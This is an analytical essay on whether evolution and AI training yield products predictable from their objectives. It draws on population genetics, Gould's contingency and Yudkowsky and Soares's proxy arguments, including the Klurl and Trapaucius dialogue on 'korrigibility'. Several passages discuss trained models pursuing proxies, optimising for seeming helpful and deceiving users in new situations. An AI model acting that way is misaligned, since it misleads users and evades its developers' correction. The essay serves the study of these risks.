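# Can the products of an optimisation process be predicted from its objective? Evolution and AI training

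## What it means to predict the products of an optimisation process

An optimisation process keeps some variants and discards others according to one quantity, its objective. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) claim that someone who knew only the objective could not predict what the process would produce, and that this is true of both natural selection and AI training. For example, natural selection favours whatever leaves descendants, but someone who knew only that rule would have no reason to expect the peacock, a bird trailing a metre and a half of ornamental feathers.

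The claim matters in practice because developers choose a training objective and hope the product will match it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put it bluntly in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where the fourth chapter is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". One of the chapter's questions, as listed in the book's online companion, *Resources for Chapter 4*, is why an AI trained to be helpful would end up wanting the "wrong" things. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small gap between what training rewards and what the trained creature pursues can become large when its circumstances change. In this dispute, "product" can mean a bodily trait, a whole organism, a trained model, or a behaviour or preference of an organism or model.

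### Natural selection and its objective

Natural selection needs variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Natural Selection* takes these conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin and illustrates them with Darwin's wolves. Some wolves have longer legs, so they run faster, catch more prey, starve less often and leave more pups, which inherit the long legs. Many rounds of selection, each building on the last, can turn a light-sensitive patch into an eye.

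The conditions contain no mention of legs or eyes. They do not even settle whether a population will go on changing, as a standard model of a gene with two variants, *A* and *a*, makes plain. If *p* is the share of *A* among all copies of the gene and *q* the share of *a*, the share of *A* in the next generation is

p′ = (w_D·p² + w_H·pq) / (w_D·p² + 2w_H·pq + w_R·q²)

where w_D, w_H and w_R stand for the fitness of organisms with two copies of *A*, one copy and none. Set the three values at 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, and *A* spreads until *a* disappears. Raise the middle value to 1.1, and the population settles at three-quarters *A* and stays there. Selection favours the better reproducers in both cases. The difference lies in a single number, and an observer could learn that number only by studying the organisms.

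Counting an animal's own offspring is too crude a measure of reproductive success, since worker honeybees spend their lives raising the queen's young. In the 1960s, William Hamilton proposed inclusive fitness instead. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, define it as the number of offspring an individual would have without social interactions, plus the effects of its actions on the number of offspring that it and others have, each weighted by its relatedness to the individual affected. Relatedness is 1 to oneself, one-half to a full sibling, one-eighth to a cousin and zero to a random member of the population. The sum excludes help the individual receives because, as Wild and West (2026) explain in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, that help is counted in the inclusive fitness of whoever gave it,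 and counting it twice leads to wrong predictions.

The best-known result is Hamilton's rule, which says that selection favours helping a relative when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is the relatedness between actor and recipient, *b* is the number of extra offspring the recipient raises, and *c* is the number the actor gives up. Suppose a bird gives up one chick so that a full sibling can raise three more. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, so *rb* is 1.5, which exceeds 1, and a gene for helping spreads. If the bird helped a cousin instead, with a relatedness of 1/8, *rb* would be only 3/8 and the gene would decline.

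Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, notes that Darwinism rules out any goal for the evolutionary process itself, although the organisms it produces behave in goal-directed ways. Selection has an objective in roughly the sense that waves sorting shingle on a beach by size have one. Some quantity determines what stays where, but nobody chose that quantity.

Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, makes the idea more exact. Where adaptations build up through many small changes, selection favours a new variant if and only if it raises its bearer's inclusive fitness, so inclusive fitness is the criterion for improvement. Birch distinguishes this from the stronger thesis that organisms end up close to the best possible design. He argues that whether they do depends on how stable the environment is, how strong chance effects are and how the genes underlying a trait work,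 and that biologists have to check this case by case. The criterion also holds only under certain conditions, chiefly that the effects of different social acts on offspring number are at least approximately additive. Biologists still disagree about inclusive fitness, and Wild and West wrote in reply to colleagues who want to replace the concept. A criterion for improvement can be used to predict which of two variants will win, but not which variants will arise or how far the process will get.

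Knowing the objective can mislead someone even about which trait will evolve, if she applies it to the wrong entity. Okasha describes males of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* that carry a variant X chromosome whose genes disrupt the production of sperm carrying a Y chromosome. These males produce far fewer viable sperm than normal males. The trait evolved because it benefits the X chromosome, though anyone reasoning from the fly's reproductive interests would have predicted that it wouldn't.

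What a product pursues can also differ from the objective of the process that produced it. Okasha discusses freshwater plankton that rise and sink each day in response to light. The animals track light, but the habit probably benefits them through something that goes along with light, such as escape from predators. Light is a proxy because it accompanied reproductive success where selection took place, but it can fail to do so elsewhere. In the AI debate, the usual example of a proxy is the sweetness of ice cream.

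### Gradient descent and reinforcement learning

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. A large model has billions of them. Developers usually start with random weights, feed the network examples and compute a "loss", a score that falls as the outputs improve. For a language model, the loss is high when the network gave little probability to the word that came next in a text. Developers then use calculus to find how quickly, and in which direction, the loss would change if each weight were increased slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient. Gradient descent shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss (new weights = old weights − step size × gradient) and repeats this many times. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another companion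 text to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, classes both gradient descent and natural selection as optimisers that "blindly adjust inner parameters" until the outward behaviour fits. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* goes further, arguing that under a few assumptions the expected change of a trait in evolution follows the gradient of fitness. On this account, evolution approaches gradient descent in the limit, though gradient descent needs far less computation for each step.

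Reinforcement learning suits tasks where nobody can supply the right answer but a person or program can grade an attempt. The system makes moves in a game or writes a piece of code and receives a number, the reward. Training then changes the weights so that actions that preceded a high reward become more probable and actions that preceded a low one become less probable. In the simplest version, the change in the weights equals step size × reward × the gradient of the logarithm of the action's probability, so gradient descent is often used here too. Training can reinforce only the actions the system tries, much as selection can act only on the variants that arise. The training program uses the reward to alter the weights, but whether the trained system comes to pursue the reward, or something that merely accompanied it in training, is a separate question, as it was with the plankton.

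### Knowledge and level of detail

People who disagree about whether optimisation processes are predictable often have different predictors in mind. One predictor might know only the objective, another might also know the materials and the environment, and a third might also have seen how earlier runs turned out. People may also have different predictions in mind, such as a broad trend, a type of solution or an exact form. Flight shows how much predictability depends on both what the predictor knows and what is being predicted. The verdicts below are judgements, and a biologist might adjust some of them slightly.

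| What the predictor knows | "Animals will take to the air" | "They will fly with flapping wings" | "One group will have feathered forelimbs as wings" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The objective only | No basis | No basis | No basis |
| Also the materials and environment: small animals with limbs, dense air, food and safety above ground | A fair bet | A fair bet, since muscle power leaves few other ways to stay up | A guess; skin or a stiff membrane would also serve |
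| Also earlier outcomes: insects and pterosaurs have flown, and some small dinosaurs have feathers | Strong grounds | Strong grounds | Plausible for one lineage, far from certain |

Writers who call evolution unpredictable tend to be thinking of the first row or the last column of the grid, while those who reply that evolution repeats itself usually mean the bottom left-hand corner. Both could be right about flight. The grid also fits AI training, where the materials are the network's design and its training data, and the earlier outcomes are previous models. Hardly any developer knows only the objective, so showing that a model can't be predicted from its objective alone doesn't automatically show that its developer can't predict it.

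A prediction also can't start from data that already include the outcome. Hamilton's rule, in its most general statistical form, holds for practically any case of selection, but Birch points out that anyone with enough data to fill in its terms exactly could calculate the evolutionary change directly. He compares the rule to a state-by-state breakdown of a United States presidential election, which restates the national result and cannot forecast it.

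### Replaying the tape of life

The most famous argument that evolution is unpredictable comes from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. His book *Wonderful Life* (1989) is about the Burgess Shale, a Canadian deposit of fossil sea animals about 505 million years old. Many of their body designs left no descendants, but the group that included *Pikaia*, a possible ancestor of the vertebrates, did. Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to a time before these losses and playing it again to see whether the same groups would survive. They would survive every time if they owed their success to better anatomy, but if survival was largely a matter of luck among well-adapted forms, each replay would have different survivors. Gould expected different survivors, and he calculated that ten can be drawn from a hundred designs in more than 17 trillion combinations. *Replaying the Tape of Life*, published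 by Bayesian Spectacles, quotes him calling the actual course of events "sensible enough in retrospect" but "utterly unpredictable and quite unrepeatable".

Gould called this contingency, and the philosopher John Beatty (2006), in *Replaying Life's Tape*, found two ideas in it. The first is unpredictability, which means that evolution can reach different outcomes from the same starting point in the same environment. Beatty traces this to chance in which mutations occur and in what order. The second is causal dependence, which means that the outcome varies with the starting point. Beatty contrasts this with a marble at the bottom of a bowl, which could have rolled there from anywhere inside the rim and whose position shows no trace of where it began. Whales, like fish, have no legs, but they still have rudimentary pelvises because they descend from four-legged animals. Selection had different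 variations to work on in their ancestors than in the ancestors of fish.

If there is only causal dependence, someone who knows just the objective can't predict the outcome, but someone who also knows the starting point may be able to. If there is unpredictability as well, several outcomes remain possible even when the starting point is completely known. Everything ends in the same place only when neither holds, as with the marble, and only then could knowing the objective and the environment be enough.

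Gould wavered about how the replay should start. Beatty, in a later essay also called *Replaying Life's Tape*, shows that *Wonderful Life* has the tape restart in some passages "from an identical starting point" and in others after a slight change to an early event. Beatty prefers the identical start. The altered version amounts to sensitivity to initial conditions, where small differences grow into large ones, and it doesn't explain how the first small difference arose. It is also compatible with strict determinism. A deterministic process could give the same result at every exact rerun even if nobody had precise enough measurements to predict that result. A replay therefore directly tests whether a result is repeatable, which is different from whether it is predictable.

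*Gouldian arguments and the sources of contingency* argues that Gould's case needs contingency that arises from particular kinds of process, so the fact that life could have gone otherwise is not enough to support it. The claim about objectives also depends on where the contingency comes from. An asteroid that wipes out half the competitors makes the history of life harder to forecast, but it is little evidence of whether someone could have predicted the products of selection left to run.

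### Evidence for and against the claim

The claim that the products of an optimisation process cannot be predicted from its objective gains support when runs with the same objective, starting point and environment produce different results at the level of detail under discussion. It gains more support when well-informed people commit to a forecast and get it wrong, or when a process regularly produces things that reasoning from its objective would have ruled out.

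Successful forecasts would count against this view if somebody made them before the facts were known, based them on the objective and a stated amount of other knowledge, and made them specific enough that they could have been wrong. Evidence that very different starting points lead to the same product would also count against it, since the start would then matter less than Gould supposed.

Much of the evidence both camps cite is weaker than it appears. It is easy to explain a trait after it has evolved, as Gould concedes in his phrase about retrospect. Lists of traits that evolved several times, such as eyes and wings, need a count of the lineages that faced the same pressures but never evolved them. A prediction also has to fix the level of detail beforehand, because a bat's wing and a bird's wing can count as one outcome or two depending on how specifically we describe them.

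For AI, the level of detail that matters in a prediction depends on what people need to know. A developer usually does not need to predict the exact sentences a model will write, and correctly predicting that its loss will fall does little to reassure her. She does need to know whether the model will deceive its users in situations that training never covered. That prediction falls between the other two in detail, and it concerns behaviour outside the conditions in which anyone measured the objective.

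## The outside observer who tries to predict human tastes

The fourth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025) opens with two alien visitors, Klurl and Trapaucius, who watch apes on the savannah and try to work out what the apes' descendants will want. Yudkowsky and Soares use such aliens to argue that an observer who knows how a mind came about still knows little about what it will pursue once it has more power and options.

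### The argument from proxies

Reduced to premises, the argument of the chapter and its online supplements runs roughly as follows.

1. Selection spreads whatever drives improve reproduction at the time. These tend to be simple ones, because animals have to eat and mate long before they can understand why.
2. Such a drive aims at a proxy for reproductive success.
3. Intelligence and technology give creatures options that their ancestors never had, and some of these satisfy the proxy without serving the objective.
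4. Someone who knows only the objective can't work out which proxies the creatures will have, or which later options will satisfy those proxies best.
5. Gradient descent also keeps whatever works during training, so developers can't work out from a training objective what a much more powerful AI will want.

The last premise depends on how closely AI training resembles evolution. The biological cases bear on the other four.

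Yudkowsky and Soares begin with squirrels in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, one of the supplements. Squirrels with a slight urge to hide nuts survived more winters than squirrels without it, and over many generations the urge became a compulsion. Hiding nuts as part of a plan to survive until spring and breed would require a brain that understands winter, food and mating, and the squirrel's ancestors had to get through the winter before they had one. So squirrels simply want to hide nuts, and they do it badly. A footnote cites a handful of studies in which they failed to recover more than 70 per cent of what they had hidden. It also mentions beavers, which plug holes when they hear running water but ignore visible leaks that experimenters have made silent. The beavers are better evidence for a proxy than the squirrels, since a forgetful planner would lose nuts too, whereas an animal that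 wanted to keep its pond full would plug a leak it could see.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain human taste in the same way. For our ancestors to prefer nutritious food as such, selection would have needed genes for a concept of health, genes for knowing which flavours go with it, and genes connecting that knowledge to appetite. Connecting the taste of sugar to pleasure was far easier, and it worked as long as sweet food was mostly nourishing. Then people invented fast food, Oreos and Doritos, the examples Soares gave on Clearer Thinking. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in a footnote that knowing about nutrition sometimes changes what people eat, so the taste for sugar doesn't determine human diets by itself.

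The account of empathy in *Human Values Are Contingent* is more speculative. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that early hominids needed to predict their friends and rivals, and that the easiest way was to use their own brains as a model, since other hominids' brains worked in much the same way. In their account, hominids came to feel some of what they simulated, which is why we wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe. Aliens who became good at mathematics before they began living in large groups might have evolved something else, such as loyalty in proportion to shared genes. An AI starts without a humanlike brain to use as a model, so it has to learn about people some other way. Yudkowsky and Soares compare someone who expects it to develop empathy to someone who expects a robot arm to be full of blood because they have only seen living arms. They offer no experiment for this and admit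 that they have oversimplified the story. Their account shows only that kindness might have been an accident of our ancestry.

Culture makes the aliens' task harder still. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the Christian belief in a God who made all human beings contributed to the near-abolition of slavery, so Klurl and Trapaucius would have had to foresee the course of religious history as well as the biology of apes. This is much harder than predicting a taste for sugar, because nearly everyone likes sweet things, whereas a belief in universal equality took hold in some societies and not in others.

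Yudkowsky and Soares also draw two different conclusions from the argument. They write that the link between training and what an AI cares about is "possibly not predictable in principle", but also that its preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours. The second claim is a prediction, and ignorance alone can't support it. The economist Robin Hanson challenged them on this in his blog post about the book, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* He thinks the argument proves too much. Human descendants will also change through selection and training, so by the same reasoning we should expect them to want strange things and kill anyone weaker. He also doubted that past selection or training lets us predict nothing at all. A reply under his post compared such change to altering an engine's blueprint, where random alterations ruin the engine but a competent engineer's need not. This comparison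 exempts our descendants from the argument only if someone competent is steering cultural change, and it doesn't address Hanson's doubt about prediction.

### Bear fat with honey and salt

In the chapter's most famous example, the aliens know that humans evolved to crave fat, sugar and salt. They predict that humans will want raw bear fat covered with honey and sprinkled with salt flakes, but humans make ice cream. Because the aliens already know the proxies, the example concerns only whether they can predict what will later satisfy those proxies.

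Yudkowsky originally used ice cream to make a different point, that nothing in the ancestral environment combined so much sugar, fat and salt. A reader objected that this was plainly false. Ice cream is about 20 per cent sugar and 10 per cent fat, while equal parts of honey and animal fat come to 41 per cent sugar and 50 per cent fat, and our ancestors had access to both. Yudkowsky conceded the point but argued that the analogy had become more meaningful, because people's favourite treat now seemed to depend on details, such as being cold, that nothing obvious about ancestral life would suggest. The new version is better, but we should be cautious about the example, because he took it to illustrate his argument both when he thought ice cream was the most extreme combination of the three and after he accepted that it wasn't.

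In November 2025 the blogger Signore Galilei tested the aliens' prediction by serving bear fat with honey, salt flakes, bread and crackers at Inkhaven, a gathering of bloggers (*I ate bear fat, to prove a point*, 2025). Galilei used rendered fat to avoid the parasites in raw fat. About ten people came, and six scored the snack and ice cream out of ten in a survey. Three preferred ice cream, two preferred bear fat and one rated them equally, and both foods averaged 8.5. Galilei gave the snack a 6 or 7 and thought it would make a better appetiser than dessert.

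Six answers can't settle much, and Galilei gave several reasons to discount them. The respondents had chosen to try bear fat and had stayed long enough to fill in a survey. They may have enjoyed the novelty. They were comparing a food they were eating with a memory of ice cream, and the honey and salt may have been of better quality than the ice cream they remembered. The test does show that the aliens' answer was not absurd, since at least some people like bear fat with honey and salt very much.

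Yudkowsky replied that bear fat "sure is not a popular treat in supermarkets". He suspected that some of his followers had talked themselves into liking it to prove him wrong, or hadn't cared much for ice cream in the first place. He asked why, if a third of tasters really preferred bear fat, nobody was betting on it as a commercial success. Others answered that bears are wild animals and that nobody could get a steady supply of their autumn fat even for a food truck. Sales depend on cost and habit as well as taste, so they are a fair measure of what people end up eating but a poor measure of what they would enjoy most. The aliens were wrong about what people end up eating. Galilei drew the same distinction and thought that Yudkowsky's argument still had some merit, because ice cream is what we mass-produce.

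Several commenters thought that the aliens could have done better with a little more effort, because several facts point away from raw bear fat and towards cream and plant sugar. Much of the energy in food is lost at each step of the food chain, so raising animals that eat meat is inefficient. Bears are also dangerous and don't live in herds. The aliens should therefore have expected humans to farm plant-eaters and to favour milk, which provides calories without killing the animal. Sugar from plants is easier to produce in bulk than honey. A bowl of pure fat would make many people feel sick, whereas cream is fat dispersed in water and is easier to digest in quantity. An animal that risks catching parasites from raw meat also has good reason to find it disgusting.

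The farming argument explains why we don't eat bears, but not why we prefer cream to other animal fats in desserts. Pigs and cattle supply plenty of fat, yet lard with honey and salt is not a popular dessert. The argument from digestion has to explain that preference, and neither argument explains why people like the cream frozen. One reader suggested, admittedly as speculation, that cold dulls a sweetness people would otherwise find excessive.

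Another commenter raised a more awkward problem for Yudkowsky. If people preferred bear fat and ate ice cream only because bears are hard to farm, they would switch to bear fat as they grew richer and more capable, and their behaviour would move towards what the aliens had predicted. Yudkowsky's argument requires greater power to move behaviour away from the prediction. The commenter still accepted the argument, because people who could engineer any food, or redesign their own taste buds, would be unlikely to stop at bear fat. That may well be true, but the argument then rests on a conjecture about the future instead of a fact about ice cream.

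The commenter who had argued from farming and digestion rejected a challenge to predict another oddity of evolution, one whose answer he didn't already know. He argued that aliens who had crossed space to get the answer right would watch humans tame wolves, and would abduct a few people to see how they coped with a meal of pure fat. They could correct their forecast at each stage and wouldn't need to see the whole route from the beginning. This is a reasonable account of how people usually manage uncertain projects, but these aliens would know far more than evolution's objective and could check their work. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that AI developers will have unlimited retries, so for AI much depends on whether the checks would reveal a problem before it became irreversible.

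### The debate between Klurl and Trapaucius

In October 2025 Yudkowsky brought the two aliens back in *On Fleshling Safety*, a dialogue of about 23,000 words that he asks readers to treat as nonfiction in a fictional frame. Klurl and Trapaucius are intelligent machines who build space stations. Trapaucius once seeded a lifeless planet with a simple chemical replicator. On his last visit, 20,000 years before the story begins, he found soft-bodied creatures there, which he calls fleshlings, making stone axes and bows.

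Trapaucius is sure that the humans can't have built nuclear weapons since then, because their muscles are too weak to spin a centrifuge and any one of them would die of old age before learning all the necessary skills. Klurl points out that creatures who wanted a centrifuge would look for another source of power and divide the work among themselves, and the two machines find thousands of warheads when they arrive.

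Their longer dispute is about what the fleshlings want. Machine parents design their children to accept correction from whoever made them, a trait the dialogue calls "korrigibility". Trapaucius has seen young fleshlings obey their parents, so he concludes that they are korrigible and will hand over their precious metals when they learn that he created them. Klurl agrees that selection favours children who listen to their parents, but says that many drives would have that effect, such as "love", "imitation" and "respect". These would explain the obedience Trapaucius saw, but none would necessarily extend to a stranger who demands iridium. Korrigibility seems simple to Trapaucius because machines have a word for it, although it takes many kilobytes of code to implement.

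Klurl also puts numbers on his reasoning. If one outcome is *k* times as likely as each of *n* rivals, and nothing else is possible, its probability is

k / (k + n)

Klurl asks whether the known pressures favour korrigibility strongly enough to outweigh the number of alternatives. He is not claiming that everything is unlikely because many things are possible. An outcome ten times as likely as each of a thousand rivals has a probability of only about 1 per cent, but if selection favours it by a trillion to one and there are only ten rivals, it is almost certain.

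This is the most useful part of the dialogue because it replaces a vague dispute about whether "anything could happen" with two quantities that someone might try to estimate. But Klurl doesn't estimate them for the fleshlings, and one commenter complained that the case needed a quantitative justification grounded in reality. The answer also depends on how we count outcomes. Trapaucius's prediction looks weak if we treat love, imitation and respect as three rivals to korrigibility, but he was right if all four count as "some tendency to defer to one's elders".

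Critics of the dialogue objected mainly that Klurl is right only because Yudkowsky knows how Earth turned out. Nearly every possibility that Klurl raises is true of humans. One critic wrote a parody in which a character fears that a random number generator will next show 8,888,888,888. He gives no reason for choosing that number, spends the conversation dismissing his friend's bad arguments, and turns out to be right. The critic thought that *On Fleshling Safety* misleads readers in the same way, because they see Klurl's guesses come true and conclude that he reasoned well, although Yudkowsky supplied both the guesses and the outcome. The critic also asked why Klurl finds stone tools so alarming but not beaver dams or spiders' webs.

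A defender replied that Klurl isn't forecasting love or nuclear weapons. Klurl says only that Trapaucius should not rule them out, and he agrees when Trapaucius points out that Klurl never made an exact prediction. A real example is best for showing that something should not be ruled out, since nobody can dispute that it is possible. The defender accepted that the coincidences make the story less believable, but denied that its lesson depends on them.

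That defence works well for the argument about weapons, where Trapaucius has claimed that something is impossible and one counterexample refutes him. It works less well for the argument about motives, where Klurl says that korrigibility is improbable, because examples of other drives can't establish a probability. Another commenter objected that if Klurl can think about selection and come up with love, imitation and respect, which humans do feel, then selection must narrow the possible drives a good deal. But this objection has the same flaw as the dialogue, since Klurl guessed so well only because Yudkowsky, who knows what humans feel, wrote his guesses.

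Trapaucius is also a convenient opponent, because Klurl never has to answer the usual argument for expecting today's AI systems to go on following instructions. As one commenter noted, people who expect this claim that following instructions in ordinary language is a pattern already present in the systems' training text, that developers have trained the systems to adopt it, and that it will carry over to new situations well enough. They don't usually claim that obedience is the natural way for any mind to think.

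### Hindsight on both sides

A thought experiment can refute a claim about what must happen even when its inventor already knows the outcome. Contraception, for example, counts against the claim that selection for reproduction must produce creatures that always try to reproduce. But the thought experiment can't show how common such surprises are, because Yudkowsky picked ice cream for being surprising. Humans also want water when they are thirsty, warmth when they are cold and safety for their children, and the aliens could easily have predicted these. To find out how good the aliens are at prediction, we would need to pick human desires at random and count how many they foresaw.

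Yudkowsky also made up the aliens' wrong answer, and his choice of raw bear fat makes them look foolish. One commenter noted that changing a few of the odder details gives something like maple-glazed bacon, which is fatty, sweet, salty and popular.

His critics have the same difficulty. Those who argued for cream and plant sugar already knew that the answer was ice cream, and the one who raised digestion admitted that he had thought of it only after experiencing what eating pure fat is like. Other facts would have led the aliens to a different prediction. Most mammals lose much of their ability to digest milk sugar after weaning, and an alien who knew this might have ruled out ice cream with equal confidence.

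How well the aliens do depends on the level of detail. They are right if they predict that humans will seek out food rich in fat and sugar, and Galilei's tasters support this. If they understood farming and digestion, they might also have had a fair chance of predicting that humans would make such food from farmed animals' milk and plant sugar, though nobody has shown this without knowing the answer. Nobody has suggested how they could have predicted a frozen dessert in a cone. Missing that detail is not a serious failure, and the ice cream example by itself is weaker than its fame suggests.

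The book's example of sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories, is stronger, because the aliens could get it wrong even at the broadest level. If they knew only that eating evolved to provide nourishment, they would have no reason to expect people to make it. They could predict much of what they would otherwise miss if they also knew the proxy. For example, if they knew that the tongue responds to certain molecules and doesn't measure energy, they could have foreseen that something other than sugar might taste sweet.

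It is therefore important to know which proxy a process has produced, and a broad description may leave out the difference that matters. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that training data for an AI assistant fit two targets equally well, "do what's genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the human say you're being helpful". A forecaster who said that the model would care about something to do with helpfulness would be right in both cases, much as the aliens were right about fat and sugar. But the developer needs to know which target the model has learned, and she can't find out from the objective if both would have earned the same score in training.

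## How one objective can lead to many outcomes in evolutionary theory

The arguments about ice cream relied on hindsight, because everyone already knew what humans eat. A mathematical model avoids some of this hindsight, because the modeller has to state the objective, the starting point and the environment before working out whether a population must reach one outcome or could reach several. In evolutionary theory, several outcomes are possible when mutations interfere with each other, or when mating preferences evolve together with the ornaments they favour. Biologists have also argued, with less mathematics, that many traits began as side effects or changed their use over time.

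### Mutations that interfere with each other

Biologists often describe selection as a climb on a fitness landscape, a metaphor that the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced. Each genotype, or combination of gene variants, is a place on the landscape, and the height of that place is the genotype's fitness. A single mutation is a step to a neighbouring place. *Reciprocal Sign Epistasis between Frequently Experimentally Evolved Adaptive Mutations* (2011) explains that on a smooth landscape with one summit, any path that keeps going up leads to the best genotype. A rugged landscape has several peaks, and a population can get stuck on one of the lower ones.

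Two sites in the genome are enough to make a landscape rugged. In an invented example, one site can mutate from *a* to *A* and the other from *b* to *B*.

| Genotype | Fitness | Genotypes one mutation away |
|---|---|---|
| *ab* (the start) | 1.00 | *Ab* (1.10), *aB* (1.05) |
| *Ab* | 1.10 | *ab* (1.00), *AB* (0.90) |
| *aB* | 1.05 | *ab* (1.00), *AB* (0.90) |
| *AB* | 0.90 | *Ab* (1.10), *aB* (1.05) |

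Either mutation alone is an improvement, but having both is worse than having neither. *Ab* and *aB* are therefore both fitness peaks, because any single mutation from either one lowers fitness.

Which peak the population reaches depends partly on luck. Even a useful mutation often disappears while it is rare, because its few carriers may happen to die young. Suppose that the two mutations arise equally often, and that each one's chance of spreading to the whole population is proportional to its advantage. The advantage is 0.10 for *A* and 0.05 for *B*, so the probability that the population ends at *Ab* is

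0.10 / (0.10 + 0.05) = 2/3

and the probability that it ends at *aB* is 1/3. A population that reaches *aB* will probably stay there, although *Ab* is better. It would have to lose *B* first, and fall to 1.00, or gain *A* first, and fall to 0.90, and in both cases selection would tend to remove the first carriers. Two populations can thus start out identical, live in identical environments, undergo selection for the same thing and still differ for as long as the landscape keeps its shape.

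Geneticists call this kind of interaction reciprocal sign epistasis, meaning that whether each mutation helps or harms depends on which variant is present at the other site. A landscape can have more than one peak only if it contains such an interaction. Saona, Kondrashov and Khudiakova (2022), in *Relation Between the Number of Peaks and the Number of Reciprocal Sign Epistatic Interactions*, worked out the minimum number of these interactions required for a given number of peaks. But when there are more than two sites, the interaction doesn't guarantee a second peak, because a mutation at another site may open a way round the valley.

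Two good mutations might also clash because fitness is often highest when a gene or protein is moderately active, according to *Mechanistic causes of sign epistasis and its applications*. If the starting genotype makes too little of some enzyme, either mutation might bring production to about the right level, while both together would overshoot. *Ab* and *aB* would then be two genetic routes to the same result. A forecaster would be right every time in predicting that enzyme production would rise to roughly the best level, but wrong at least a third of the time in predicting which mutation would cause the rise.

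The gap between broad and exact predictions widens as the number of interacting sites grows. If a genome contained thirty independent pairs like this one, there would be more than a billion possible final genotypes. The most likely, with *Ab* at all thirty pairs, would occur about once in 190,000 runs. Yet nearly all runs would have *Ab* at 15 to 25 of the pairs, so the overall gain in fitness would vary much less than the genotype.

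Populations can also escape from lower peaks, or avoid them. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* points out that some kinds of population can cross fitness valleys, though many cannot. In a very large population, carriers of *A* and of *B* would appear at almost the same time and compete directly, and the fitter *Ab* would usually win, so the odds of two to one hold only where mutations are rare. Landscapes also differ in how rugged they are, and *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor TetR* (2024) describes a real one that has many peaks but can still be climbed. How often a population gets stuck must therefore be measured for each landscape.

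### Ornaments and the preferences for them

The peacock's tail makes its owner easier to catch, but the objective is reproductive success, and a male can gain more from extra matings than he loses in safety. Someone who took survival to be the objective would have ruled the tail out. Mead and Arnold (2004), in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection*, regard it as settled that such ornaments exist because of female choice. Why females prefer them is still disputed.

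The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher suggested an answer early in the twentieth century. Suppose that some females prefer longer tails than others, and that both tail length and preference are heritable. A female who picks a long-tailed male will tend to have long-tailed sons, and daughters who share her preference. Genes for long tails and genes for preferring them therefore end up in the same families. When long-tailed males win more mates, the preference spreads along with the tails, which increases the advantage of a long tail in the next generation. Fisher thought that the tail and the preference might keep growing ever faster, a process biologists now call runaway selection.

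In 1981 Russell Lande turned the argument into a model in which many genes affect each trait. Uyeda, Arnold and colleagues (2009), in *Drift Promotes Speciation by Sexual Selection*, set it out in full. Let z̄ be the average size of the male ornament, ȳ the average size that females most prefer, and θ the size that is best for survival. The ornament stops changing when the pull of female preference equals the pull of survival:

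(ȳ − z̄) / ν² = (z̄ − θ) / ω²

Here ν is the width of female preferences, which is small if females are fussy, and ω is the width of the survival curve, which is small if a departure from the best size is very dangerous. If we write α for ν²/ω², the condition becomes

ȳ = (1 + α)z̄ − αθ

This is the equation of a straight line, and every point on it is an equilibrium. Suppose that the best tail length for survival is 10 units, that ν² is 5 and that ω² is 50, so α is 0.1. A population can then be at equilibrium with tails of 10 and a preference for 10, tails of 15 and a preference for 15.5, or tails of 20 and a preference for 21. In the last two cases, more males would survive if all tails were shorter, but selection doesn't shorten them, because a single short-tailed male among females that prefer long tails would lose more in matings than he gained in safety.

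The line exists because Lande assumed that being choosy does not reduce a female's survival or fertility. Selection then acts only on the ornament, and the preference changes only because its genes tend to be inherited with the ornament's genes. For each unit that tails lengthen, the preference rises by B/G units, where G is the heritable variation in tail length and B measures how strongly the genes for tail length and preference are associated. The population moves towards the line and stops there if B/G is less than 1 + α, but runs away from it if B/G is greater. In the example, balance requires the preference to rise by 1.1 units for each unit of tail length. If it rises by 1.5, the gap between the tails females prefer and the tails males have keeps growing, and so does the selection for longer tails.

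A runaway can't continue forever in a real animal, and it may not be the usual outcome. Mead and Arnold think that populations more often settle on the line, because a runaway requires more extreme genetic values. *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating* reports simulations of several kinds of mate choice, one of which never met Lande's condition for a runaway. But outcomes on the stable line are nearly as hard to predict as those of a runaway. Lande and Arnold (1985) describe evolution along the line as "indeterminate", because selection doesn't favour one point over another and genetic drift (random changes in gene frequencies) can carry a population either way.

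Uyeda and colleagues used this model to simulate pairs of populations that started at the same point, with tails at the best length for survival, and had identical selection and genetics. They counted a pair as substantially isolated if males and females from different populations would mate only about a fifth as readily as those from the same one. With an effective population size (roughly, the number of breeding animals) of 1,000 and one plausible set of parameter values, 9.1 per cent of 10,000 pairs had reached this level after 2,000 generations and 44.5 per cent after 10,000. When the populations were five times as large, the final figure was about 10 per cent. With weak preferences and strong natural selection, it was zero at every population size they tried. Drift along the line can therefore turn identical populations into something like separate species, but only under some conditions.

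### What happens when choosing is costly

Real females often spend time and energy comparing males, and they may meet predators while they do it. In 1991 Andrew Pomiankowski, Yoh Iwasa and Sean Nee published a model that included such disadvantages. *Signaling efficacy drives the evolution of larger sexual ornaments by sexual selection* (Tazzyman, Iwasa and Pomiankowski, 2013) uses a version of it and describes two phases of evolution. The population first moves quickly to the line of equilibria, much as in Lande's model. The disadvantages of choosing then push it slowly along the line to a single point, where females have no preference and the ornament is the best size for survival. In the example, tails of 15 and tails of 20 would both shrink back to 10.

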